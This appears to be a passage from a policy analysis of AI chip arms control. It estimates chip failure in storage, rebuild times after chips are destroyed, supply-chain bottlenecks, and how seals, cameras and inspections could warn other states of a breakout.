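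Newer systems look somewhat better. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in that job. Faulty GPU processors, once the main cause, accounted for only 7.4%, partly because Meta had become quicker to remove malfunctioning chips.

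Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of the failures produced error codes that a reset, reboot or restart normally clears.

Permanent losses seem to be much rarer. By Zeoli's count, operators of Delta, a research computing system in Illinois, replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. However, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where the vendor had to repair many of the faults. The rates differ so much partly because each operator counts different things.

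None of these rates measures how many chips would be lost in storage. Chips in service suffer wear that stored chips avoid, and their operators keep finding and removing the weak ones. Damage in storage can build up for years before anyone notices it. Multiplying an annual failure rate by ten years of storage would therefore give the wrong estimate, which could be too high or too low.

*GATE* (2025), a model for forecasting AI's economic effects, assumes that the world loses 30% of its computing stock each year. It bases this on Titan's GPUs, which lasted 2.8 years on average. But Titan had the resistor defect, and the GPUs installed in 2017 as replacements lasted significantly longer. The 30% figure is therefore a better indication of how quickly a bad batch can fail than of the normal rate.

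The closest thing to a test of old hardware is a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip three generations older than the B200. Cao, Guo and colleagues stress-tested used chips, rejected the unsuitable ones and ran the rest for a year with 10% spares (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026). They had 58 incidents, 50 of which needed only a reset. The other eight destroyed five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. These results are encouraging for anyone restarting old servers, but the chips came from the second-hand market, not from years of storage, and the failure counts exclude chips that failed the initial tests.

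### If 2%, 10% or 30% of the chips fail on restart

The loss figures for the reference stockpile are assumptions. A reasonable guess is 2% for a few years of controlled storage and 10% for a decade in less careful conditions. A damp building or a defect like Titan's might cause a loss of 30%.

The loss of computing power is easy to calculate, but the repairs are harder because the broken chips would be scattered among 125,000 eight-chip servers. If each chip fails independently with probability *p*, the share of servers with eight working chips is

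(1 − *p*)⁸

If 10% of the chips failed, only 43% of the servers would be intact. Technicians would have to strip some damaged servers for parts to repair others, then retest the repaired ones. The table assumes that the same teams do this retesting and can test 25,000 servers (200,000 chips) a month.

| Chips that fail | Chips left | Servers with no failed chip | Servers to repair and retest | Added delay | Time to perform 10²⁷ FLOP |
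|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 | None | 29 days |
| 2% | 980,000 | 85% | 16,000 | 3 weeks | 30 days |
| 10% | 900,000 | 43% | 59,000 | 2.3 months | 32 days |
| 30% | 700,000 | 6% | 80,000 | 3.2 months | 41 days |

With 10% failures, the last usable chips would be running in month ten instead of at the end of month seven.

These delays are probably too long, because real faults tend to cluster. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one GPU at Delta produced 99% of the worst type of memory error. Most of these errors appeared during early testing. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. A violator could therefore set aside its worst servers and lose little computing capacity.

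Spare chips would restore the full million but would not remove the need for retesting. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a state to declare the spares too. Spare processors, power supplies, network cards and seals would be easier to get because ordinary data centres use many of the same parts.

Chips that pass the tests but keep failing under load are another problem. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on a new cluster of just over 1,600 AI chips. At that rate, a million chips would have about 3,400 a day. Disruptions become less frequent as engineers learn what causes them. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta reports that the failure rate for training on its new AMD chips had more than halved from its peak.

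How much failures slow training also depends on the training method. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and lose 10 of those minutes to recovery, so it would train for only 44% of the time. Letting the unaffected groups of chips keep training, as in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, raised this to 80%.

### How newer chips make old ones obsolete

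Cao and colleagues compared four generations of Nvidia chips running a 70-billion-parameter model. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Chip | Tokens per second from eight chips | Electricity cost per token, relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 95 | 41 times |
| A100 | 8,642 | 2.4 times |
| H100 | 19,885 | 1.3 times |
| B200 | 37,045 | 1 |

The B200 had newer software, which probably widened its lead. The V100 did especially badly because each chip had too little memory for so large a model. It was about 210 times slower than an H100 on this model, compared with about 17 times slower on an 8-billion-parameter model. These tests measured the speed of running models, and the ratios could be different for training.

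A government breaking an agreement would not care much about its electricity bill, but it could run out of electrical capacity. With a fixed grid connection, it would get less computing done with A100s than with H100s. A stored chip one or two generations behind would be less attractive but still useful.

Software support could end before the hardware fails. CUDA, the software that programs use to run on Nvidia chips, stopped supporting the V100's generation in August 2025, after eight years, according to Zeoli. A violator could keep using old versions if it had saved them, but its engineers would have to adapt newer training code themselves. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program to run modern models efficiently on the V100. Better software could also make an old chip like the A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch, according to an Alpine Macro analysis quoted by Ma (2025)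 in *What happens to old AI chips?*

Investors disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, thinks two to three years is realistic. He estimates that big technology companies will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming longer lives. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* also argues for a short life, citing heat, electrical stress and faster new models. The National Law Review reports that Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers in 2025, while Meta lengthened its own estimate.

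Recent evidence from the rental market weakens Burry's argument. In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reported that H100 rents had fallen 70% from their peak. But the price of a one-year contract had already hit its low of $1.70 an hour that October, and it rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to Zeoli. The cloud company CoreWeave has since rented out A100s, which launched in 2020, until 2029, as 박 (2026) reports in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now claims a chip life of at least eight years.

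Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that old chips can still work does not prove that the accounts are right or that the investment paid off. The accounts hardly matter for an arms control agreement, because chips that are no longer profitable to run can still train a forbidden model.

### Stored chips under a production halt

All these comparisons assume that factories keep making better chips. Cao and colleagues found that a V100, which cost $10,000 at launch, sold for $60 by March 2026, mostly because buyers had better options. If an agreement let production continue, sealed chips would fall behind in the same way. At Plan A's rate of growth, a stockpile equal to 5% of running capacity in 2030 would equal 0.05% three years later.

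If production stopped, the stored chips would stay as close to the state of the art as they were when inspectors sealed them. They might even improve relative to the chips still in use, which would be wearing out. Scarcity may already be raising prices. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) reports that B200s were selling for 158% of their original price in October, and that more efficient models were making older chips more valuable.

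Better algorithms would have a much larger effect than scarcity. Suppose the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, a stockpile of *N* chips, of which a share *f* has failed, can do the work of

*N* × (1 − *f*) × *aᵗ*

of today's chips. At the recent threefold annual improvement, a 30% failure rate would reduce the value of a million stored H100s after five years from about 240 million of today's chips to 170 million. If 30% of the remaining chips failed every year, as *GATE* assumes for the world's stock, the figure would still be about 41 million. The real gain could be smaller, because some new algorithms may need features that old chips lack and a halt would probably slow research.

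Physical decay cancels this gain only if the share of chips lost each year reaches 1 − 1/*a*. For a threefold annual improvement, that share is two-thirds, far more than any of the failure rates above. If the improvement slowed to 10% a year, a loss of 9% would be enough. An agreement that stopped chip production but not algorithmic progress would therefore have to keep shrinking the sealed stockpile to hold its usefulness constant. At the threefold rate, only about 4,100 of the million chips could remain after five years.

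## How long it takes to rebuild after chips are destroyed

A state that has destroyed its AI chips has to buy, seize or make new ones before it can build a training cluster. The time this takes depends mostly on what has happened to the chip factories. At current rates, Nvidia takes about two weeks to ship as much computing capacity as the reference stockpile contains. If nobody had a working factory, replacing the stockpile could take many years.

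### How companies make AI chips

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes three main steps in chip-making: design, fabrication and packaging. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers. A violator could skip design if it had kept the old design files.

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines use light to print a circuit pattern on it, and other machines etch the pattern and add material, one layer at a time. The finished wafer holds dozens of usable processor dies. Meanwhile, memory companies stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a silicon base with very fine wiring. Nearly all leading AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS.

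| Stage | Rough time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the processor wafer | 3 months | General engineering expectation |
| Testing and cutting the wafer | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Making the memory | Happens alongside the processor, and must finish before packaging | Epoch AI's description |
| Packaging, final assembly and testing | 8 weeks | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Building and delivering servers | A few weeks | Assumption |

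A factory starting with blank wafers would need five to six months to produce its first finished chips. Epoch AI, in a separate model of Huawei's production, allows five months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. Building the chips into servers would take a few more weeks.

A factory that is already running has chips at every stage of production, so a violator could get chips much sooner. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished products and another $8.8 billion of partly finished ones in January 2026. It also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Those H200s alone would have replaced 70% of the reference stockpile. An agreement to destroy chips would have to cover chip makers' inventories as well as data centres.

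### World output and installed stock

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing capacity of 23 million H100s, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month. Google's chips added another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

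Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. If the same margin applies to Nvidia's 2026 figure, the company takes 10 to 24 days to ship a million H100-equivalents.

Estimates of the installed stock go out of date quickly. In January, Epoch AI put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put it at around 20 million. Adding Nvidia's 2026 output gives 38 to 43 million by the end of the year, without counting what Google and other chipmakers add. Epoch AI also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the same growth from those two estimates would give 39 to 52 million. A total of 40 to 50 million therefore seems reasonable, although it includes delivered chips that are not yet installed and old ones that have been retired. At that size, the 1.5% of chips that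 Plan A's planners expect to miss would be at least 600,000 H100-equivalents.

About 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. The reference stockpile would be about 3% of the American stock but more than a fifth of China's.

### Calculating the rebuild time

The time needed to regain a stock of chips is

*T* = *D* + *S*/*R*

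Here *D* is the delay before the first new chips are running, *S* is the number of chips to replace, and *R* is the number the violator can add each month. *R* can't exceed the number of chips the violator can obtain or install each month, whichever is lower. If production climbs steadily to its full rate instead of starting there, rebuilding takes longer by half the length of the climb, so a six-month climb would add three months.

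Suppose an agreement destroyed all of the world's AI chips, say 45 million H100-equivalents, but left the factories running. Nvidia and Google together ship about 2.6 million a month, so they could replace the entire stock in 17 months, even if production stopped growing.

### Four possible states of the factories

Destroying chips gains very little time if factories are still making AI chips, because a violator needs only a small share of their output. Five percent of Nvidia's 2026 shipments would be about 96,000 H100-equivalents a month, close to the 100,000 a month that a violator could probably install. Getting more chips would not help much unless the violator could also install them faster. With two months to arrange deliveries and prepare the data halls, all one million H100-equivalents would be running after 12 months. That is five months later than with chips sealed in place, and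 no later than with chips stored as servers.

The violator would still need its suppliers to cooperate. If the United States were the violator, its government could give orders to Nvidia, but most of the processors come from Taiwan and much of the memory from South Korea. If those countries stopped deliveries, the United States would have to rely on stocks and domestic factories.

If the agreement instead banned AI chips but let the factories make other things, it would affect each part of the supply chain very differently. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. The wafer factories could keep making chips for phones and computers, and return to AI processors without changing much equipment. Memory companies could use their wafers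 for ordinary memory. But the machines for stacking memory and packaging AI chips would be mostly idle, and their owners might sell or scrap them.

Rebuilding the reference stockpile would not take many of those machines. The figures below are based on assumed values of 40 working H100 processors per wafer, 25 finished chips per packaging wafer, and $15 per gigabyte of memory.

| Component | Needed for one million H100s | World output or capacity | Time at full capacity |
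|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 25,000 | 1.09 million in the last quarter of 2025 | 2 days |
| HBM | 80 million gigabytes, worth $1.2 billion | $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 | 10 days |
| Packaging wafers | 40,000 | 90,000–110,000 a month by the end of 2026 | 11–13 days |

If a tenth of the packaging equipment survived, it could package about 250,000 H100s a month, more than the violator could install. The main delay would be the six months it takes to turn the first wafers into working servers. At 100,000 chips a month after that, the rebuild would take 16 months.

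Factories that have shut would take longer, even if their owners preserved the equipment. Nobody seems to have closed a leading chip factory for years and then reopened it, so any figure is a guess. Engineers would have to restore the clean air and chemical supplies, recalibrate hundreds of machines and bring the number of defects back down. They would probably need help from the companies that built the machines. If this work took a year and making the first chips took another six months, the delay would be 18 months.

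If the factories are gone, the violator has to build new ones. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and did not start volume production there until late 2024, even with experienced engineers and willing suppliers, which a violator might lack. Five years is a reasonable assumption for the first chips if other companies still make chipmaking equipment. If the equipment makers had also closed, the decade or more that Scher and colleagues mention would be more realistic.

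| State of the factories | First new chips running | One million running, at 100,000 a month | One million running, at 50,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still making AI chips | After 2 months | Month 12 | Month 22 |
| Making other chips | After 6 months | Month 16 | Month 26 |
| Shut and preserved | After 18 months | Month 28 | Month 38 |
| Dismantled, but equipment still on sale | After 60 months | Month 70 | Month 80 |

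Chips sealed in place would all be running by the end of month seven. Destroying them would therefore delay a violator by five months if it could still buy from busy factories, and by more than five years if it had to build its own.

### Suppliers that are hard to replace

ASML is probably the hardest to replace because it is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. According to *The Chip of the Iceberg* (EMC², 2026), ASML needed nearly two decades to make the technology work. It has never sold one of the machines to China.

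TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors, and two or three of its plants probably make most AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes memory as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

Packaging is easier to expand. It was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, but TSMC raised its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Removing only the packaging equipment would hardly affect phones and ordinary computers, which might appeal to negotiators, but a government with access to the same suppliers could replace much of the equipment within a year or two. Removing EUV machines would cause a longer delay and do far more damage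 to the rest of the economy.

### What inspectors could watch

If production continues, inspectors would learn most at the memory and packaging plants, where nearly all the work is for AI chips. AI chips are also easy to recognise there because they have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor.

Counting processor wafers would be much less useful. The 25,000 wafers needed for a million H100s are less than 1% of the world's annual output, so a factory might be able to disguise them as wafers for another product. Inspectors would need to follow the dies from the wafer factory through packaging and testing to the finished server.

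They also couldn't assume that every AI chip has HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses a cheaper kind of memory with lower bandwidth, according to Epoch AI. A violator could do the same to avoid the HBM plants, but the chip would be less suitable for some kinds of work.

Chip-making equipment needs stricter rules than chips do, because a shipment of chips adds to a country's stock once, while a new factory adds to it for years. A country could join an agreement, build up its factories while a member, and then leave. EUV machines would be fairly easy to track, because ASML makes all of them and each one weighs about 165 tonnes.

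### Rebuilding without leading factories

China is the most important example of a state that can't count on TSMC or foreign memory companies. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. Together they would equal 880,000 H100s, or 73,000 H100s a month. The H100-equivalents given below for each chip are rough figures, calculated by dividing Epoch AI's total.

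| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would fall to about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 42,000 a month. Only about 10,000 of those would have HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026 and Chinese HBM production to support about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. A more speculative calculation, with optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, gives 12 to 18 million in 2030. If that happened, 50,000 a month would be far too low an estimate of production for a breakout in the 2030s.

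China has more room to expand production of processors than of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. A government preparing to break an agreement would therefore do better to stockpile HBM, or to convert ordinary memory production to HBM, than to build more processor factories.

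The CFR estimate is more pessimistic, implying that Huawei could increase its production a hundredfold by 2027 and still make less than half as much as Nvidia. CFR also calculates that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Purchases and smuggling would both shrink if other countries stopped making AI chips or monitored every sale.

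Huawei's chips may also be less useful for training than their computing capacity suggests. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

SMIC makes its best chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from ASML, printing each fine layer in several passes. Killian (2026) explains in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* that this is slower and more expensive than using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. If China had to replace its DUV machines, it could now buy from its own manufacturers. According to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), the Shanghai company SMEE claims that over 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing systems are Chinese and that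 the machines are entering volume production.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers are aiming for only five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. But five machines might be enough to rebuild the reference stockpile. If each machine can print 50,000 layers a month and each wafer needs 50 printings, five machines could process 5,000 wafers a month. If each wafer produced 20 working Huawei chips, each worth half an H100, the output would be 50,000 H100-equivalents a month. All these inputs are assumptions, and a factory full of new machines would probably start well below that rate. A materials scientist quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) had not yet heard of mass production on a Chinese DUV machine announced years earlier.

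Chinese EUV machines are much further away. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype EUV light source in October 2026. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. Langdao Silex promises a commercial version in three to five years, but a light source is only one part of an EUV machine, and the experts Jo consulted doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade.

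### Data halls that outlast the chips

A violator that kept its data halls could prepare them during the six months the factories would need to make the first chips. Even an empty building might be ready in time if the violator matched xAI's pace at its second Memphis site.

However, old halls may lack the liquid cooling that many newer racks need, and Chinese replacement chips would also use more electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger supplies 170 megawatts to its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the reference stockpile's 1.4 gigawatts could run at most about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and fewer once cooling is included.

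China may soon have more data halls than it can fill with chips. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that the government has drafted a plan for a national network of AI data centres by 2028, with 80% of the chips made in China. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At the same cost, the $295 billion network would hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents, including three million from Chinese companies. Huawei would need more than three years to make those three million at its 2026 rate. If the government built the halls on schedule, they could be ready for chips made in a later breakout.

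### The rebuild schedule for the worked example

In the worked example, a state has destroyed the million chips in the reference stockpile but kept its data halls. Its own limited chip industry has been making other products. The state brings no new chips online for six months and then adds 50,000 H100-equivalents each month, so all one million replacements are running by the end of month 26.

Both figures are assumptions, but the evidence gives no strong reason to change them. Six months matches the time it takes to turn blank wafers into working servers. The rate of 50,000 a month is slightly above what Huawei could make in 2026 without foreign memory and well below its expected output for 2028. It is also 2.6% of Nvidia's current shipments, so it could represent a state that diverts a small part of the world's supply.

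A smaller cluster would be ready much sooner. If *N* is the number of chips in millions, a violator that has destroyed its stockpile will be behind one that sealed its chips in place by

4 + 15*N* months

If the chips were destroyed rather than sealed, the full million would be ready 19 months later. Four of those months come from the later arrival of the first chips, and the other 15 from the slower monthly rate. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be ready five and a half months later. If new chips arrived at 100,000 a month, the gap for the full million would be nine months, and at 25,000 a month it would be 39.

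## How much warning other states would get

A long breakout time protects other states only if they notice the violation early enough to respond. If *T* is the breakout time, *D* is the time until other states detect the violation, and *A* is the time they need to agree on what they saw and what to do, the time left to act is

*T* − *D* − *A*

Warning time is the breakout time, *T*, minus the time it takes to detect the violation, *D*. Suppose chips sealed in place could start running 60 days after a violation begins, and other governments need 30 days to decide on a response. If they detect the violation on day 3, they have 27 days to carry out their decision, but if they detect it on day 30, they have none.

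In the worked example, a state that has destroyed its chips has its first new ones running after six months, or about 180 days.

| Day of detection | Sealed in place: warning time | Sealed in place: left to act | Destroyed: warning time | Destroyed: left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 days | 27 days | 177 days | 147 days |
| 30 | 30 days | None | 150 days | 120 days |
| 123 | None | None | 57 days | 27 days |

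Destroying chips gives other states more warning than sealing them, unless those states would take more than 120 days longer to notice new chip production than to notice a broken seal. A late response also does less harm if the chips were destroyed, because the violator gains 50,000 new chips per month of delay instead of 200,000 unsealed ones.

An analysis of Iran by the Washington Institute, a US think tank, makes a similar calculation. If Iran tried to conceal a violation, inspectors would need at least two months to analyse environmental samples, and probably another month for a second set of samples and Iran's explanations. Other countries would then have three or four months to act, which the analysis calls "an extremely short time".

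### Signs of a restart and signs of a rebuild

Some signs of a breakout can appear before the state has clearly broken any rule.

| Path | Possible signs before a clear violation | Signs once the violation has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | Rehired staff, orders for pumps, coolant and spare parts | Broken seals, lost camera signals, cooling plant running, rising power use |
| Stored as servers or parts | The same, plus new or newly emptied data halls elsewhere | Broken seals, lost camera signals, trucks leaving the warehouse |
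| Destroyed, factories making other products | Orders for memory and packaging machines, new data halls | AI processors on the production lines, new servers arriving at data halls |
| Destroyed, factories shut or gone | Rehired chip engineers, orders for chipmaking tools, new construction | Preserved machines running again, then the same signs as at a working factory |

The agreement determines which actions count as violations. If it required approval for every new packaging machine, for example, ordering one without approval would itself be a violation.

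Power use is a useful sign of a restart because a sealed hall draws almost no power. At the reference stockpile's ratio of power to chips, even 10,000 restarted chips would draw about 14 megawatts, which a meter on the supply line would detect immediately. The violator could use generators instead, but they would need fuel deliveries and produce hot exhaust, which could also reveal the restart.

People might also reveal the plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, partly because governments could start using them with little preparation. How well these methods work would depend on how many people took part in the violation and how loyal they were. A rebuild would probably involve more people than a restart, since it needs factory workers and suppliers as well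 as data centre staff.

### How seals and cameras work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses two kinds of seal. A passive seal closes a loop of wire or optical fibre and has a unique number and markings. It has no electronics, so inspectors can't tell that someone has opened it until they next check it. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop and records every opening, and some active seals can report remotely. Inspectors also have to examine the container, because a violator could cut through the back of a cabinet and leave the seal intact.

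Sealing each of the reference stockpile's 125,000 H100 servers would be a lot of work. The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals worldwide in 2021. Newer chips with the same computing capacity would fill only about 5,600 racks. Inspectors could also seal the doors of each hall and use cameras to watch for anyone getting in another way.

A lost camera signal is harder to interpret than a broken seal. In 2021, a sabotage attack destroyed the IAEA's cameras at Karaj, an Iranian nuclear site. Al-Monitor's *Iran will permit IAEA to replace damaged cameras at nuclear site* (2021) reports that the attack happened in the summer, but Iran and the agency agreed on replacements only in December. A dispute of similar length over sealed chips would outlast the 60-day restart.

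Monitoring can also stop altogether. The attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 led to a complete suspension of inspections, according to a statement by the IAEA's director general (IAEA, 2025). Iran and the agency did not agree on how to resume them until September. A war or an attack could therefore leave a chip stockpile unmonitored for months, even if its owner had not planned to break the agreement. Destroyed chips would not need monitoring during that time, but chip factories would.

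The IAEA's glossary says that an alarm from a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean anyone has removed material, and that inspectors check the material itself to find out. For chips, they would visit the site, count the servers and compare serial numbers. The glossary also lists replacing missing items with dummies and borrowing material from another site during an inspection as concealment methods. A violator could do the same with empty server cases or borrowed servers, so inspectors would need to open some of the servers and visit several sites at once.

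They would not need to open them all. Suppose a violator secretly emptied 56 of the 5,600 racks, taking about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors opened 280 racks at random. The chance that they would find at least one empty rack is about

1 − (1 − 280/5,600)⁵⁶ = 94%

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for checking AI agreements vary in maturity and need more research and testing. But sealed storage could rely mostly on tools that nuclear inspectors already use.

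### How often inspectors would need to visit

The IAEA bases its inspection schedules on how quickly a state could turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. It calls this the conversion time and assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities and the rest of the weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the detection goals below from an older edition of the IAEA's glossary.

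| Material | Conversion time | Older goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of these materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

By this measure, chips sealed in place are roughly comparable to used reactor fuel. Destroyed chips are closer to low-enriched uranium if the state still has chip factories.

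Cochran thought the goals for plutonium and highly enriched uranium made little sense. A state could turn the metal into bomb parts well before the one-month goal, and even a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The state could finish the conversion before IAEA staff had time to report to the agency's board and the board had time to go to the UN Security Council. He added that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency was short of resources and member countries resisted.

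A chip agreement could avoid this mistake by working backwards from the response. If inspectors rely on visits alone, the longest safe gap between visits is

*T* − *A* − *R*

where *R* is the time needed to carry out the response. With a 60-day restart, a 30-day decision and a response that takes 20 days, inspectors would have to come at least every 10 days.

If inspectors visited on a fixed schedule, a violator would break the seals just after a visit. Random visits prevent this but can leave long gaps. If random visits averaged one every 10 days, there would be a 37% chance of no visit in the first 10 days and a 5% chance of none in the first 30. Active seals and power meters would cover the gaps.

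Some of the IAEA's ordinary rules would be too slow to warn other states that sealed chips were being put back into use. Under its standard agreements, routine inspections of a sealed store of nuclear material can take up no more than 50 person-days a year. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice before most routine visits to sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice elsewhere, although it can make some visits unannounced. It usually sends the state a formal statement of the results within 60 days, by which time sealed chips could be running.

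Keeping inspectors on site would be feasible because a large stockpile needs only a few sites. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors who regularly work in the field. It reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, an average of fewer than three per site. Keeping ten inspectors at each of five chip stores would take 50 people at a time, plus enough others to rotate the shifts.

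### Why inspectors should watch the exits

For chips in a warehouse, inspectors also need to know where every server goes. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of a transfer, so any truck leaving unannounced would be a violation. Similarly, the IAEA normally requires two weeks' notice before a state prepares more than a small quantity of nuclear material for shipment abroad.

Arms control also has a precedent for watching exits. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, according to *If you can't trust, then verify*. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. A server is much smaller than a missile, so inspectors at a chip warehouse would have to check nearly every vehicle, though little should be leaving a sealed warehouse.

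If the inspectors missed the chips leaving, finding them again could be difficult. The table uses the reference stockpile's power and computing assumptions, together with Scher and colleagues' judgments about which data centres intelligence services could find.

| H100s at one site | Power | Chance of finding the site | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Hard to hide | 7 hours |
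| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably findable | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | May be quite difficult to find | Nearly 10 months |

The largest sites can be detected by their size and power use, and many are already public. Sites with about 1,000 chips pose the most difficulty, because intelligence services might not find them and each could reach the proposed limit on training within a month. A violator that moved a warehouse's chips to 1,000 such sites could also use low-communication methods to train across them. It would lose some efficiency and would need staff and secrecy at every site.

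Chips sealed in place are less likely to disappear in this way, because their owner would have to take apart a working data hall to move them. New chips from a secret production line could be scattered from the start, with no seal or register to show that they exist.

### Lawful preparation

A violator could do much of the preparation before breaking a seal. Suppose it spent four weeks rehiring staff, buying parts and refilling its cooling system, and described this as maintenance. If it then broke the seals on day 29 of a 60-day breakout, governments that took 30 days to decide on a response would have only one day left to act, even if the alarm were instant.

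Inspectors could prevent part of this by draining the cooling system and sealing its pumps and valves. The violator would then have to break a seal before starting the slowest work. On the shortest schedule estimated earlier, it would still need about five weeks after that. A broken seal would be a more reliable warning, but if governments took three days to confirm it and 30 to decide how to respond, they would have only two days left.

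The problem is worse for servers in a warehouse. A country could lawfully build an ordinary data centre with plenty of power and liquid cooling, run other computers in it for years, and clear a hall when it was ready to break out. After the alarm, it would only have to drive the servers there, install them and test them. If it matched xAI's pace, it might start using its first chips in about a month. Moving chips to a warehouse could give less warning than sealing them in place, even though the full stockpile would take longer to install.

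An agreement could require countries to report large new data halls, but it could hardly ban them without disrupting ordinary cloud services. A new hall is also weak evidence of its owner's intentions, because companies build them all the time.

Replacing destroyed chips would involve the same ambiguity. A wafer factory could pass off AI processors as another product, so inspectors might notice nothing until the processors reached a packaging plant. Based on the production times given earlier, that would happen about 100 to 120 days into a six-month rebuild. Other states would then have 60 to 80 days of warning, not much more than the 57 days from a seal alarm on day 3.

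Storage would therefore look better than its short breakout time suggests. Inspectors can get a clear alarm at once from a few known buildings, but they might have to piece together evidence of a rebuild from wafer counts, tool orders and hiring at many scattered plants. This is probably the best reply to the claim that sealed chips are too dangerous to keep. The reply is weaker if inspectors can track memory orders or the preparation of packaging lines, because they might then notice a rebuild within a month and have 150 days' warning.

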